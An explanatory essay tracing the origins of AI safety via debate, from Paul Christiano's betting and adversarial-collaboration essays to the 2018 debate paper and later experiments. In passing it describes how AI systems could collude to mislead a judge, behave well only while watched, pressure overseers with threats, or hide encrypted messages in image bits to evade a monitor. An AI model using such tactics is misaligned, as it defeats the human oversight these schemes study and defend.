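# The origins of AI safety via debate, up to the 2018 paper

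## The problem of judging work you could not have done yourself

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions honestly when people can neither answer them nor check the answers without help. Two AI agents answer the same question and argue over their answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each agent for winning. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then working at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (May 2018).

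Christiano had also proposed amplification, another method for the same problem. A human splits a hard question into subquestions, AI assistants answer those, and the human combines the answers. The AI then trains on the result so that it can give the combined answer by itself and serve as a better assistant next time. Both methods grew out of work that Christiano had been publishing since 2014, much of it on a blog about what he called AI control. In one early scheme, rival arguers bet on what a judge would conclude. In another, an employer pays one team to find fault with another team's plan.

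### The overseer's difficulty

One common way to train an AI system is to have an overseer, which can be a person or a process, score its work or compare two attempts. The training procedure then adjusts the system to produce more of what scored well. When AIs argue with one another, the overseer has the narrower job of a judge, who knows less than either arguer and decides which one is right.

The method depends on accurate scores. If the overseer can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, training pushes the system towards good answers. If she cannot, both get the same score, and the answer that only looks good is often easier to produce. Irving and colleagues want to address this during training because they expect the behaviour and incentives of a finished system to be difficult to fix.

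In his blog essay *Adversarial collaboration*, Christiano illustrates this problem with an employer whose staff are much smarter than he is. The employer first wants a good layout for the components on a chip. He needs no special insight, because he can collect proposals, test them and pay according to the results. He then asks the same staff to design an AI that will be smarter than any of them and will act on its own in the world. He can build what they propose and watch it in a range of environments, but his tests cannot distinguish an AI that shares his values from one that serves the staff, because an AI loyal to the staff would also behave well while he was watching.

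The employer can still read the proposals and pay only for those that he understands and finds clearly good. Christiano grants that people may recognise a good idea they could not have had themselves. But paying on this basis rewards the staff for proposals that are "convincing to me rather than actually good", and more complicated proposals leave more room for subtle faults. The employer could accept only ideas that pass a very demanding inspection, but Christiano replies that this could take more effort than the employer would need to come up with the ideas himself, in which case there was little point in hiring clever people.

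He calls the employees in this story "very cutthroat reward-seekers", but the same difficulty arises without bad intentions. An AI with no loyalties, which training has simply shaped towards high scores, will produce convincing errors wherever they score well. Irving and colleagues describe this milder form of the problem, in which a system's behaviour may be too hard for a human to understand without help, or its answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the human to notice. Bad intentions matter more for remedies, because a critic can also act in bad faith.

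The overseer is also short of time. Christiano (2014), in *Of arguments and wagers*, imagines that Alice and Bob disagree about whether raising the minimum wage is a cost-effective way to fight poverty, and that both care what a third person, Judy, thinks. If Judy had their background knowledge and were willing to think about the issue for as long as they have, she could hear all the arguments and decide for herself. Usually she has much less time and knowledge than they do, and often she cannot even understand the relevant considerations. The application Christiano had in mind was "delegating decision-making to very intelligent machines", where the overseer's time is much scarcer than the arguers'. His essay *Delegating to a mixed crowd* sets the harder goal of arbitrating extremely frequent and extremely complicated arguments between extremely smart parties while spending almost none of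 his own time.

An overseer who could verify any single answer with a week of study would fail if she did not have a week for each one. So a scheme has to do more than give her more information. It has to find the small part of the dispute that deserves her attention, without relying on her to know where to look.

### Tasks to demonstrate, tasks to judge, tasks that need a critic

Irving and colleagues order tasks by what a human can contribute to the training. In the first kind, the human can demonstrate the task, such as labelling an image or using a robotic gripper to pick up a block. A system that imitates people well does the task as they would, including any biases in their examples. In the second kind, the human cannot perform the task but can judge an attempt. Few people could work out the commands that make an oddly built robot do a backflip, yet anyone can see whether it did one,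 and researchers can train the robot on those judgements.

For still harder tasks, the human cannot tell whether an attempt is right even after seeing it. The paper suggests training a system both to give answers and to point out flaws in answers, so that the human can weigh an answer together with the case against it.

The paper compares these rungs to classes of problems in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much computation they need. Let q be a question, and let H be the human, idealised as a quick procedure that returns yes or no. If the human can demonstrate a task, the answer is H(q). If she can only judge it, the system must find an answer x that she accepts, which the paper writes as ∃x H(q, x), where ∃ means "there exists". If she needs a critic to judge it, she must accept x whatever criticism y an opponent raises against it, written ∃x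 ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for every".

Demonstration corresponds to the class P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and judgement corresponds to NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Adding a critic gives a class that most computer scientists believe is larger than NP, so an overseer with a critic should be able to supervise tasks that she could not supervise alone. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. Its weak point is H, the human judge, because the formula does not account for a real judge's fatigue, misreadings and prejudices.

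The paper uses the everyday example of choosing where to go on holiday. A traveller who knows the world well can decide for herself. One who does not can choose between an adviser's suggestions of Alaska and Bali, and she picks Bali because it sounds warmer. But if her passport will not arrive in time for a trip abroad, she may approve Bali with complete confidence, unaware of the problem. If a rival adviser mentions the passport, she sees the mistake at once, without needing any knowledge of travel.

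Irving and colleagues then add that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks, so the objection fails and Bali is possible after all. The traveller's choice would have gone from Bali to Alaska and back to Bali as she listened, so if she had stopped the conversation when she felt sure, she could have settled on either. Irving and colleagues conclude that the argument should continue until one side no longer expects to change her mind with another statement, however certain she feels before then.

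The passport objection sounded convincing but was misleading, which is the fault the critic was supposed to correct. A criticism is itself a piece of work that the human has to judge. The natural response is to look for a flaw in the criticism, and then for a flaw in that second criticism. This is recursion, which means applying a procedure to the parts of a problem, then to the parts of those parts, until each piece is small enough to check directly. In the holiday case, the last piece is how quickly the passport service works, which the traveller can look up. Debate and amplification both depend on whether difficult questions can generally be broken into pieces that a layperson can check, and that depends on both the questions and the people.

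Someone also needs an incentive to find the flaws. An agent rewarded for a pleasing answer gains nothing by exposing its weak points, and two agents that shared a reward could both benefit from leaving the human with a pleasing but wrong answer. Debate therefore sets the agents against each other in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so each can gain by exposing the other's errors.

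Even a motivated critic will miss flaws it is too weak to see, and a human critic would fall behind as the system improved. Debate therefore relies on self-play, in which a system trains by playing a game against copies of itself. The opponent improves whenever the system does, so the critic keeps pace with the answerer. Programs trained this way were already very strong at Go, chess and shogi when the paper appeared.

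Amplification is recursive, like debate, but has no opponent. The human breaks up the question herself and relies on assistants for help, so she becomes a more capable overseer as they improve.

### The people and the texts

Christiano wrote the earliest of these essays as a doctoral student. He finished a PhD in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data, in 2017. He then went to OpenAI to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend (Filan, 2021). The publications listed on his website include "Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems", from 2016, and a thesis on "Manipulation-resistant online learning". Judging by their titles, his academic work and his essays seem to have shared a concern with sources that may be trying to mislead.

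In August 2014 Christiano and Katja Grace launched AI Impacts, a website on AI trends and forecasts, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. In June 2016 he, Amodei and four others published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential early agenda for the field. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, supported his blog, according to a note on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*.

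Irving was the corresponding author of the 2018 paper and worked at OpenAI when it appeared. Christiano devised the argument schemes that preceded it, though he credits conversations with Grace for parts of *Adversarial collaboration*.

In *Recent AI safety work*, a roundup from the time, Christiano groups the three essays on arguments as ideas for getting useful work out of self-interested agents, and says that they "have a ways to go until they could be useful". He lists separately, and with more enthusiasm, his posts on approval-directed agents, which take whatever action their overseer would rate highest instead of pursuing a goal of their own. He also says he is very interested in implementing "effective debates" and keen to test some unusual proposals. He calls the connection to AI safety "more impressionistic", but says these techniques are closely linked in his mind with approval-directed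 behaviour. He was using the word "debates", and tying the idea to his other main line of work, well before the 2018 paper.

*Of arguments and wagers* appeared on the Alignment Forum in January 2020, but Christiano commented there that it was "a post from 2014". The other two essays exist as undated copies on Arbital, a website that hosted explanatory articles. The roundup presents the wagers essay as recent and marks *Adversarial collaboration* as older, so the latter probably dates from 2014 or before. *Delegating to a mixed crowd* relies on agents wagering points about what a judge will believe, so Christiano presumably wrote it at the same time as the wagers essay or soon afterwards.

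Christiano's first posts on amplification, "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", existed by 16 March 2018. A critic's summary of the approach they describe bears that date, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, published it on its blog on 19 May (MIRI 2018). The formal paper on amplification, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, followed in October.

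| Text | Subject | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial collaboration* | One team proposes a plan, another attacks it | Unconfirmed; probably 2014 or earlier |
| *Of arguments and wagers* | Arguers bet on what a judge would conclude | 2014; month unconfirmed |
| *Delegating to a mixed crowd* | Getting useful work from a mix of helpful and malicious agents | Unconfirmed; probably 2014 or soon after |
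| "Approval directed agents" | Agents that act as their overseer would approve | Unconfirmed; probably 2014 |
| "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" | First posts on amplification | Unconfirmed; before 16 March 2018 |
| *AI safety via debate* | Two agents argue before a human judge | May 2018 |
| *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* | Amplification as a training method | October 2018 |

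## Settling arguments by betting on what a judge would conclude

In *Of arguments and wagers*, Christiano imagines that Alice and Bob each want Judy to agree with them about the minimum wage, but she has too little time to follow their argument. He proposes that she make them bet on what she would conclude if she did follow it. The odds they accept give her information, and when she does have to listen, the bets pay for her time.

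### The bet

Christiano starts with an easy case, in which Judy could settle the matter herself if she thought about it long enough. She offers both arguers the same bet, in which they gain $100 if they win the argument and lose $100 if they don't. If Alice refuses, she presumably does not expect to win, so Judy can settle the case without hearing it. If both accept, Judy hears them out, and her decision settles both the argument and the bet.

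Alice and Bob are betting on what Judy will believe, so they can settle the bet by asking her, even though she may be wrong. They don't have to establish whether a higher minimum wage is a cost-effective way to fight poverty, which might take decades of evidence.

If an arguer refuses to bet at even odds, Judy learns only that the arguer rates their own chances at less than half. To find the actual probability that the argument would convince her, she looks for odds at which both arguers will bet. Suppose Alice will risk up to $3 to win $1, which means she expects to win three times out of four, and Bob will risk up to $1 to win $3, which means he expects to win once in four. Their estimates agree, so both will bet at those odds, and Judy learns that she would side with Alice with a probability of about 75%. She can act on that figure, or listen to the argument anyway if the matter is important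 enough. The idea of using betting odds to estimate a judge's verdict returned in some later debate protocols.

### How disagreement pays for the judge's time

Often both arguers will be confident. Suppose each thinks they have a two in three chance of winning, and so will risk $2 to win $1. They cannot both be right, and Judy can profit by betting against both. If she sides with Alice, she pays Alice $1 and collects $2 from Bob. If she sides with Bob, the payments are reversed. She keeps $1 either way, which makes this arbitrage, a certain profit from a difference in prices.

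In general, let *a* be Alice's estimate of her chance of winning, *b* Bob's estimate of his, and *S* the sum that a winning ticket pays. Alice will pay up to *aS* for a ticket on herself, and Bob will pay up to *bS* for a ticket on himself. If Judy sells both tickets at those prices, she pays out on only one, so her profit is (*a* + *b* − 1)*S*. When both estimates are two-thirds and *S* is $3, she makes $1. When the estimates add up to 1, the arguers agree and she makes nothing.

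Judy hears the argument only when her profit covers the value of her time, so the closer the arguers are to agreeing, the higher the stakes must be. If hearing it takes $100 worth of her time and both arguers put their chances at two-thirds, the payout has to reach $300, and each must risk $200 to win $100. At 60% each, it has to reach $500, and each must risk $300 to win $200. At 51% each, it has to reach $5,000. Judy therefore keeps raising the stakes until the arguers' odds meet or her profit from the gap between them covers her time.

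Small bets would also be misleading. Christiano points out that Alice might bet ten cents against one cent whatever she believed, if doing so helped her convince Judy. If Judy's agreement is worth $10 to Alice, she might overpay by $10 for a ticket of any size. On a ticket that pays $10, this makes her price useless as a guide to her beliefs, but on one that pays $1,000 it shifts the implied probability by only one percentage point.

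Judy's profit is the same whichever side she takes, so she has no financial reason to favour either arguer.

### Bets about parts of the argument

Christiano writes that betting on the whole question saves some time "at best", and he expects much more from betting on its parts. Alice might offer a short report on what to conclude from a particular study, and Bob might claim that the study's analysis is so bad that Judy should ignore it. Either arguer may make a claim at any time, and the other may answer with a counterclaim that he thinks represents the evidence better. They settle this smaller argument over which version is better by betting again. Either their odds converge and Judy uses the result in the larger argument, or Judy is paid out of the gap between their odds to hear the smaller one. Inside the smaller argument they can dispute further claims in the same way, so the process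 has the recursion described in the previous section, with a bet at each level.

In each of these smaller arguments, Judy decides which of two claims would have been the more helpful summary in the original argument. This can be a question of fact or a matter of judgement, such as which wording better conveys the nuances of a situation.

Christiano adds the rule that Judy must interpret a claim as she would have at the start of the argument, though she may use everything she has learned since. His example is "The ellipsoid algorithm is efficient", a claim about a method for solving certain optimisation problems. Computer scientists often call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The ellipsoid algorithm does, but it tends to be slow in practice. If Alice disputes the claim, Bob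 cannot win by explaining the technical sense of "efficient" unless Judy would have understood it that way from the start. Without this rule, an arguer could defend a claim in a narrow sense and leave Judy to rely on it in a broader one.

In this way Judy can judge disputes that are too complex for her to evaluate whole. She sees what she would have believed about each intermediate claim if she had checked it, but she never has to check most of them, because it is enough that Alice and Bob expect her to reach a certain verdict if they press the point. If an intermediate claim is also too complex for her, Alice and Bob break it down and bet on its parts.

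### Attention points

A long argument may contain hundreds of bets, and Christiano replaces the dollars with attention points, each worth a fixed amount of Judy's time, perhaps a minute. At the start, Judy hands out one point for each minute she is willing to spend on the whole question. She hears a dispute when her profit in points exceeds the number of minutes the dispute will take. An arguer who runs out of points can't make more claims or take up more of her time.

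If the points Judy wins leave the game, as seems to be the intent, her total listening time is limited. She cannot win more points than she issued, and she listens only for as long as the points she has won will cover.

Christiano says that if an argument contains N comparable claims, the stake on each should be no more than 1/√N of the total pool, because otherwise luck will matter too much. With 100 claims and a pool of 400 points, the limit is a tenth of the pool, so the arguers can stake up to 40 points on each claim and 4,000 points in all. They can stake more than the pool because a bet pays out only if Judy hears the dispute, so the same points can back many claims in turn. Each point represents a minute of Judy's time, so she issues less than seven hours' worth of points, while the bets cover claims that might take her almost 67 hours to check one by one.

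Christiano offers the square root as an intuition and does not derive it, but it matches how luck accumulates. Wins and losses partly cancel out over N fair bets, so the typical net gain or loss is about √N stakes. If Judy settled all 100 bets at 40 points each, luck alone would typically shift about 400 points, the entire pool. If she settled ten, it would shift about 126. A stake of 40 is therefore tolerable only because Judy hears a small share of the disputes, and smaller stakes would be safer. Christiano says the system works best when the pool is large compared with the stake on each claim.

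The time saved grows much faster when claims depend on other claims. Suppose each claim depends on ten others, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level then has a million claims, but a dispute that reaches it passes through only six levels. Christiano says the gap between the time Judy spends and the time she would need to check everything can grow exponentially.

The saving also depends on how strongly the arguers disagree. If each risks 40 points to win 20, Judy makes a profit of 20 points, which covers 20 minutes of her time. With 40 points at risk on each side, her profit could cover a 40-minute dispute only if both sides were almost certain of winning. The figure of 4,000 minutes is therefore an upper limit.

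### Reasons to settle without her

Any profit from a disagreement goes to Judy, so Alice and Bob have a reason to settle it without her. Suppose each thinks they have a 60% chance of winning. Each will then risk 30 points to win 20, and Judy takes 10 points from the pair whoever wins. If they could spend 4 points to find out which of them was too optimistic, they would together save 6.

Christiano suggests that Alice and Bob could do more research, ask an expert, pay Judy some points for her opinion on one key issue, or talk to her friends. They then adjust their odds to reflect what they learn. Alice and Bob resemble the two sides of a lawsuit, who often settle because a trial would cost them both money.

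The incentive works only if the arguers judge their chances realistically, and language models can be poor at this. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates on policy questions between ten language models and asked each model to bet privately on its own victory after each of three rounds. Exactly one side wins each debate, so realistic estimates would average 50%. The models' average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83%, even though they had by then read their opponents' arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended by putting their own chance of winning above 75%.

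A judge who could bet against such arguers would profit by almost half the payout at the start and two-thirds of it by the end. She would also have to hear nearly every dispute, since the two sides would almost never agree on the odds, and the arguers would use up their points on the first few claims. The models in these debates, however, had nothing at stake. Arguers might learn to bet more carefully if they lost points whenever they overrated themselves, but Prasad and Nguyen did not train them this way. Models that debated copies of themselves were much less overconfident when told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. Their estimates started at 50% and ended at 57%, and the two sides never both claimed more than 75%. People are often overconfident too, and Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters rated their chances at 65% on average.

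### Counting the trees of North America

Christiano illustrates the scheme with an argument about how many trees there are in North America. Alice and Bob are experts on the question, and Judy knows nothing about it.

In the simplest case, both experts know all the facts and one of them, say Bob, wants to mislead Judy. The experts begin by dividing the question into the number of trees in Canada, the United States and Mexico. If Bob's total is too high and his three figures add up to it, at least one of the three must be too high. Alice challenges that one. If it is the figure for the United States, they divide the country into the parts east and west of the Mississippi, and again at least one of his figures must be too high. They continue until they disagree about the number of trees on a particular hill, a disagreement Judy can easily settle.

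The three countries cover about 22 million square kilometres, so Alice and Bob would reach a single square kilometre after halving the disputed area about 25 times. In practice they should not need to, because Bob can foresee how the dispute over the hill would end and so should be unwilling to bet much on his original total.

Real experts have different information, and neither can be certain of the answer. Christiano grants that they probably would not divide the question by geography. They might compare the best guesses from several methods, or estimate the number of each type of tree on each type of land. When they can reach a rational consensus on an estimate, Judy can rely on it. Otherwise, they continue as before, except that Alice now expects a high probability of winning rather than a certainty.

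Counting trees suits the scheme unusually well, because the total is the sum of its parts and someone can go and count the trees on a hill. The opening question about the minimum wage has no such structure. Economists could divide it into effects on wages, employment and prices, but they would also disagree about how to weigh these effects, and going into more detail would not reduce that disagreement. Christiano allows judgement calls, so Judy can decide such points, but then the answer depends on her judgement.

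### Persuasion and truth

The odds estimate what would persuade Judy, so they are only as good as her judgement. If she distrusts economists, Bob can profit from knowing it, and his odds will reflect both her prejudice and the evidence, however carefully he bets. The suggestion that the arguers talk to Judy's friends illustrates this, since her friends may know a lot about her but nothing about the minimum wage.

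This hardly matters for the hill, because almost anyone who counted the trees would reach the same answer. The scheme is reliable where disputes end in checks of that kind. In other disputes, a high probability means that Judy would probably agree after hearing the arguments, and she has to decide separately how much to trust her own agreement.

A later proposal, *AI safety via market making*, has the same weakness. It trains one model to predict what a human will think about a question at the end of the process, and another to produce the argument that will move the human furthest from that prediction. This repeats until the prediction stops changing, and the developers keep the predictor. The paper notes that the human may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. As a partial remedy, each argument would come with a snapshot of the model that produced it, which the arguing model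 could later question and inspect to expose a lie.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version with language models. One copy of a model stated a probability and another copy argued against it, for up to ten judgements. Average accuracy rose by 6 to 10% for one family of models, while another gained 1 to 3% on four of five tests and lost 1% on the other. Because the test had no human judge and no stakes, it provides little evidence about Christiano's wagers. It also assumed that both copies acted in good faith.

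Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* imagines an employer with one untrustworthy expert, who can show him any selection of real evidence and so make a case for either answer. Each time the employer changes his mind within a set period, he pays the expert. An expert who stops while some remaining evidence would still change the employer's mind gives up a payment, so the most profitable strategy leaves the employer with the correct conclusion. Christiano considered this idea and, according to *AI safety via market making*, rejected it because the expert could divide the evidence into ever smaller pieces to earn more. Grace's employer also has to take in the evidence himself, whereas Judy can leave most of it unexamined but needs a second arguer willing to bet against the first.

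### Running out of points and misjudging the time

Christiano admits that attention points bring "a new set of problems" but does not list them. One is that an honest arguer can run out of points. If Alice and Bob each start with 200 of the 400 points and bet 40 at a time, Alice will have none left after five losses in a row. She can then no longer make counterclaims, so Bob's claims go unchallenged. This is unlikely to happen through bad luck if Judy usually recognises the truth. The danger is greater if Judy is consistently wrong about some kind of evidence, because Alice then loses each time she relies on it. Alice can save her points by betting on what she expects Judy to conclude, but then she is no longer arguing for what she believes.

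Points are also useful only for persuading Judy, so an arguer who cannot carry them over to another argument will stake them all on the final claim at almost any odds. Judy learns very little from those odds. Christiano expects the scheme to work best when the same people often argue about similar topics. In that setting, letting them keep their points between arguments might reduce this problem.

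Judy also has to know how long a dispute will take before she hears it. If she expects 20 minutes and collects 20 points, but then needs an hour, she has spent 40 unpaid minutes and the limit on her time no longer holds. Christiano suggests that Judy could guess, or that the arguers could bet on how long she will take or bet that she will agree with them after a given amount of effort. He does not know which would work best, but he thinks her estimate should leave out the time for any smaller arguments, since she collects a separate payment for each.

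Betting on Judy's view after a given amount of effort also changes the question to what she would believe at that point. The traveller in the previous section preferred Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again as she heard more about her passport. Judy might likewise believe one thing after ten minutes and the opposite after an hour, so an arguer with a superficially attractive case would want her to stop after ten minutes.

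### The objections of 2020

When Christiano republished the essay in January 2020, he said he still found the scheme very interesting. Readers on the forum raised several objections. Sebastian Marshall, who posts as lionhearted, wrote that he would hesitate to bet at the odds his beliefs implied. Someone who is 99% sure should in theory be happy to risk 80 to win 1. But if another careful person took the opposite side at those odds, Marshall would suspect that he had more than a one-in-fifty chance of being wrong.

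This caution makes the bets less informative for Judy. Suppose Alice and Bob both think that she would side with Alice 80% of the time. To be careful, Alice bets as if the probability were 70%, and Bob as if it were 90%. They will not bet with each other, and Judy learns only that the answer lies somewhere between 70% and 90%. Marshall thought that participants would be less cautious if arguments took little time to prepare and they had enough money to spread over many bets.

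He also suggested opening the betting to everyone. Participants would state their premises, the evidence for each, and how confident they were in every fact and causal step. Anyone whose confidence in a fact or step differed could bet on it, so the scheme would no longer need two people who wanted to bet against each other on the whole question.

The commenter cousin_it objected that the odds would depend on whether Alice or Bob was richer, and so more willing to take risks, rather than on any probability. Christiano replied that it is enough for one of them to accept a risk equal to the value of Judy's time. If all the people who think Judy would come to believe a claim cannot together risk that much, he saw no solution unless Judy risks her own attention. She can do this by giving each arguer a budget of minutes, as with the attention points, so that an honest arguer with no money can still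 get a hearing. The budget has to be large compared with the size of the disagreement.

The other objection was more serious. According to cousin_it, the scheme works best for yes-or-no questions, because on anything more complicated Alice and Bob can cooperate to mislead Judy. This is especially worrying if they are AIs. Fixing this seems to require a way for a non-expert to check a malicious expert's work, which a scheme that only chooses between two experts does not provide.

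Christiano largely accepted this. He replied that the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth, and that even a yes-or-no question goes wrong if both experts want Judy to say yes. When there are more possible answers than experts, it is less likely that any expert will happen to favour the right one. In general the scheme relies on enough experts wanting to "argue for the truth because it is the truth". The bets reward an arguer for predicting Judy correctly, but they do not give anyone a reason to care about the truth.

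The incentive to settle privately makes collusion easier. Alice and Bob save as many points by agreeing on a false number of trees in Mexico as by agreeing on the true one, and Judy does not look further once their odds match. Either of them could still profit by breaking the agreement, betting on the true number and forcing a hearing that the other would lose. Strangers might do this, but arguers who meet often have more to lose by it. The familiarity that Christiano hoped would make the bets more accurate could therefore also help the arguers mislead Judy.

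### Arguers whose time is cheap

The scheme requires a lot of work from arguers, who must put odds on every disputed sentence, prepare counterclaims and study the judge, and busy people might find it tedious. Christiano acknowledged that he had left many details open, but thought the proposal simple enough for people to try and eventually see "how it works and why it fails".

Christiano designed the scheme for very intelligent machines, which could produce a thousand counterclaims to save Judy one minute of attention. But using such machines makes cousin_it's objection harder to dismiss, because two machines with similar aims might both prefer the same false answer. Adding more agents makes it more likely that at least one will argue for the truth. In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, Christiano gives budgets of points to ten programs, believing that at least one or two of them will behave helpfully.

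## Paying one AI to find fault with another

The wagers need an opponent willing to bet against a claim. In *Adversarial collaboration*, Christiano provides one by having the employer described earlier, who cannot tell by testing whose values his staff's AI shares, hire two teams. He rewards team A for giving him a plan that he thinks is good, and team B for convincing him that it isn't.

Christiano calls the story a metaphor for the problem of controlling AI, so the teams stand for AI systems and their pay stands for a training signal. He also thinks team B could be worth hiring when the employer has a good way to measure results. B might notice that a chip layout does well on the employer's test programs but badly on everything else. Christiano does not say which parts of the proposal came from his discussions with Katja Grace.

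### How strong the critic should be

Christiano wants B to be stronger than A, ideally smarter, better informed and with longer to think. A chooses where to hide a flaw and B has to search the whole plan for it, so a critic of equal ability could easily miss it. How much stronger B should be depends on how harmful it would be for the employer to wait, compared with accepting a bad idea. A weak critic is enough for an office seating plan. An AI that will act on its own in the world might be impossible to recall, so the employer should accept a long delay to avoid a mistake.

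A stronger critic will also attack good plans more effectively. Christiano hopes that a good enough idea will look good however smart its critic is. He offers no argument for this, but the scheme depends on it. If a brilliant critic can make any plan look bad, the employer learns nothing from the criticism.

B's access to A's thinking matters as much as B's intelligence. Christiano wants B to know everything A knows and to see as much of A's reasoning as possible, which would make it very hard for A to deliberately mislead the employer. People cannot share their thoughts this way, but he suggests that two teams of machines might "literally share the same mental state". Irving and colleagues later proposed something similar for neural networks, letting one debater see the other's activations, or internal numbers.

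Two examples in MIRI's *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) show why access matters. In the first, an AI trained to write novels is less intelligent than its human reader, but it can copy an existing novel and reword it just enough to defeat a text search. The reader would see the copying at once with both books side by side, but she has to know which book to compare. In the second, system A draws pictures of cats, and a more intelligent system B checks whether A is hiding messages in them for a third system. If A encrypts its messages with the third system's public key and hides them in the least significant bits of the image, which would look random anyway, B has no effective way to find them because only the third system holds the private key needed to decode them.

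In both cases, B's job as critic would be much easier if it could follow A's reasoning, because it could see which novel A was copying or see A encrypt the message. But Christiano does not explain how B would read A's mental state. Even if B had A's activations, it would still have to work out what reasoning they represent.

### A critic who always finds something

If B is much smarter than A, it may always find some reason why A's plan is not the best one. Christiano does not think this is a big problem. He suggests allowing several rounds of rebuttal, in which A answers the criticism or changes the plan to meet it. He also suggests requiring B to find significant flaws, since even a small improvement would prove that A's plan was not the best. The employer should eventually accept a plan in which B can find nothing seriously wrong.

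Suppose, for illustration, that half of A's plans are sound, and that B talks the employer out of 95% of the bad plans and 90% of the sound ones. He accepts very few plans, and a third of those are bad. If rebuttals and the demand for significant flaws reduce B's success against sound plans to 30%, while B still defeats 95% of the bad ones, only one accepted plan in 15 is bad. A persuasive critic helps the employer only if bad plans are harder to defend than good ones.

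B may also cheat. Christiano expects it to claim that the problems are serious but too subtle to explain easily, to make "desperate emotional appeals", and to try to scare or threaten whoever would carry out the plan. He proposes letting the employer declare a tie, which means dropping the plan without paying B. The employer can then be as cautious as he likes without rewarding B for frightening him.

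The tie has two weaknesses that Christiano does not discuss. Some real flaws are too subtle to explain easily. If B finds one, the employer can safely drop the plan, but B earns nothing, so it has less reason to look for such flaws next time. A tie also deters B only if B wants the reward. If B instead wants to stop the plan, a threat that ends in a tie has succeeded. The employer also has to recognise the trick while B is trying it on him, and a much smarter B could present an emotional appeal as a technical objection.

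### What to pay the first team for

A's behaviour depends on what the employer pays it for. Christiano compares two extremes. The employer can pay A for a plan that sounds good, regardless of B's criticism, or only if the plan survives that criticism.

When A is paid for sounding good, it has no reason to fix flaws that are hard to spot, and the employer may have to reject many plans. Christiano still prefers this arrangement if it works, because A has not designed the plan with B in mind, so B's failure to find a flaw is good evidence that the plan is sound. When A's plan has to survive B's scrutiny, A will fix many of its mistakes, but it may also shape the plan so that B cannot explain the remaining problems to the employer. Christiano says he would be "(slightly)" less comfortable with a plan produced this way.

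The preferred arrangement works less well when a smaller share of plausible plans is sound. Suppose that B catches 99% of the flawed plans and never defeats a sound one. If one plausible plan in 20 is sound, about 16% of the plans that get past B are flawed, but if one in 1,000 is sound, about 91% are. These figures are invented, but Christiano warns that most compelling ideas may not be good. The employer may therefore reject plan after plan until he reaches one whose flaw B misses.

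Christiano suggests that the employer could repeat the process and learn from each rejection, so that A's next plan has to sound good to a better-informed judge. Eventually, he says, this leads back to the same concern about overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting a test too closely to do well elsewhere. A's plans would come to contain only flaws that the employer has not learned to recognise.

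He therefore adds a team C, better equipped than either A or B. One of its two possible roles is final examiner. The employer pays A for plans that survive B, and C then looks for further flaws in them. A's pay does not depend on what C finds, so A has no reason to design its plans to get past C. Machine learning researchers hold back test data for a similar reason. In AI training, the safeguard would weaken if developers kept retraining A each time C exposed a flaw, because they would gradually be training A to satisfy C as well.

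C could instead act as a coach. The employer rewards A for plausible plans, but before he hears one, C teaches him what to watch for. He penalises C if he accepts a plan that B later overturns. With only this penalty, C would be safest persuading him to reject every plan, so he would also have to penalise C when he turned down a good one. Christiano does not mention this second penalty.

Other measures could reduce the load on B. The employer could hire staff who are only just smart enough for the task, or limit A to the kinds of plans he understands best. He could ask for plans that are "demonstrably bad if they are bad at all", since a critic can always expose their flaws. He could also ask the staff how to build a better system for getting information out of staff. He could hold back the reward until he has seen a plan in action, with B helping him to design the tests, but this is of little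 use against an AI that behaves well while he is watching, which is the case that made him hire two teams. Christiano says that none of these ideas fully solves the problem. His larger aim was to find out how hard the control problem is.

### Critics who go soft

B might want the employer to accept a bad plan. A might foresee this and propose something that B will like, so the two teams can cooperate without communicating. Christiano would address this by making the rewards large enough that both teams care much more about winning than about whether the employer accepts their ideas.

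Let *R* be B's reward for defeating a plan and *V* the value B puts on the plan going ahead. If B objects and succeeds, it gets *R* but not *V*. If it objects and fails, or stays silent, it gets *V*. So B should object only if *R* is greater than *V*, however good its chances are.

For a chip layout, the employer can easily offer a large enough reward. For an AI that will act on its own in the world and secretly serve the staff, *V* might include much of what that AI could obtain for them, and the employer may have nothing of equal worth to offer. His remedy is therefore weakest for the plans that worry him most. An AI system in training might care only about its reward, in which case *V* is zero and the problem disappears, but the employer cannot confirm this by watching its behavior.

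Christiano also says that if a plan fails, the employer should ask a new team, A′, for the next one, so that A cannot earn more by having its first plan defeated. Suppose that a successful plan earns A 10 points and a defeated one earns B 10. If A can try again, it can start with an obviously flawed plan, let B collect 10 points for defeating it, and then collect 10 points for a second plan that B leaves alone. Each defeat adds another 10 points for the teams to share.

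### Ten programs, one or two of them helpful

One way to get an honest critic is to offer a larger reward. *Delegating to a mixed crowd* relies instead on the chance that a large enough group already contains one. Christiano considers ten programs, each about as capable as a person, without knowing which are helpful and which are malicious.

Each program, or agent, runs slowly in its own environment and starts with a budget of points, which it can spend on more computing power. At any time, an agent can propose an action and claim that the overseer would approve of it. The action might be an instruction to a robot, a message to show the overseer, or a change to the program that runs the whole scheme. The agent also estimates how much the overseer would willingly pay for the time it spent thinking of the action.

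Any other agent can challenge the action or the price. The proposer and the challenger then argue, and the overseer settles the dispute. If no challenge succeeds, the scheme carries out the action and pays the proposer. If a challenge succeeds, the scheme drops the action and the proposer pays the challenger. The agents can use a similar argument to decide how much the proposer owes.

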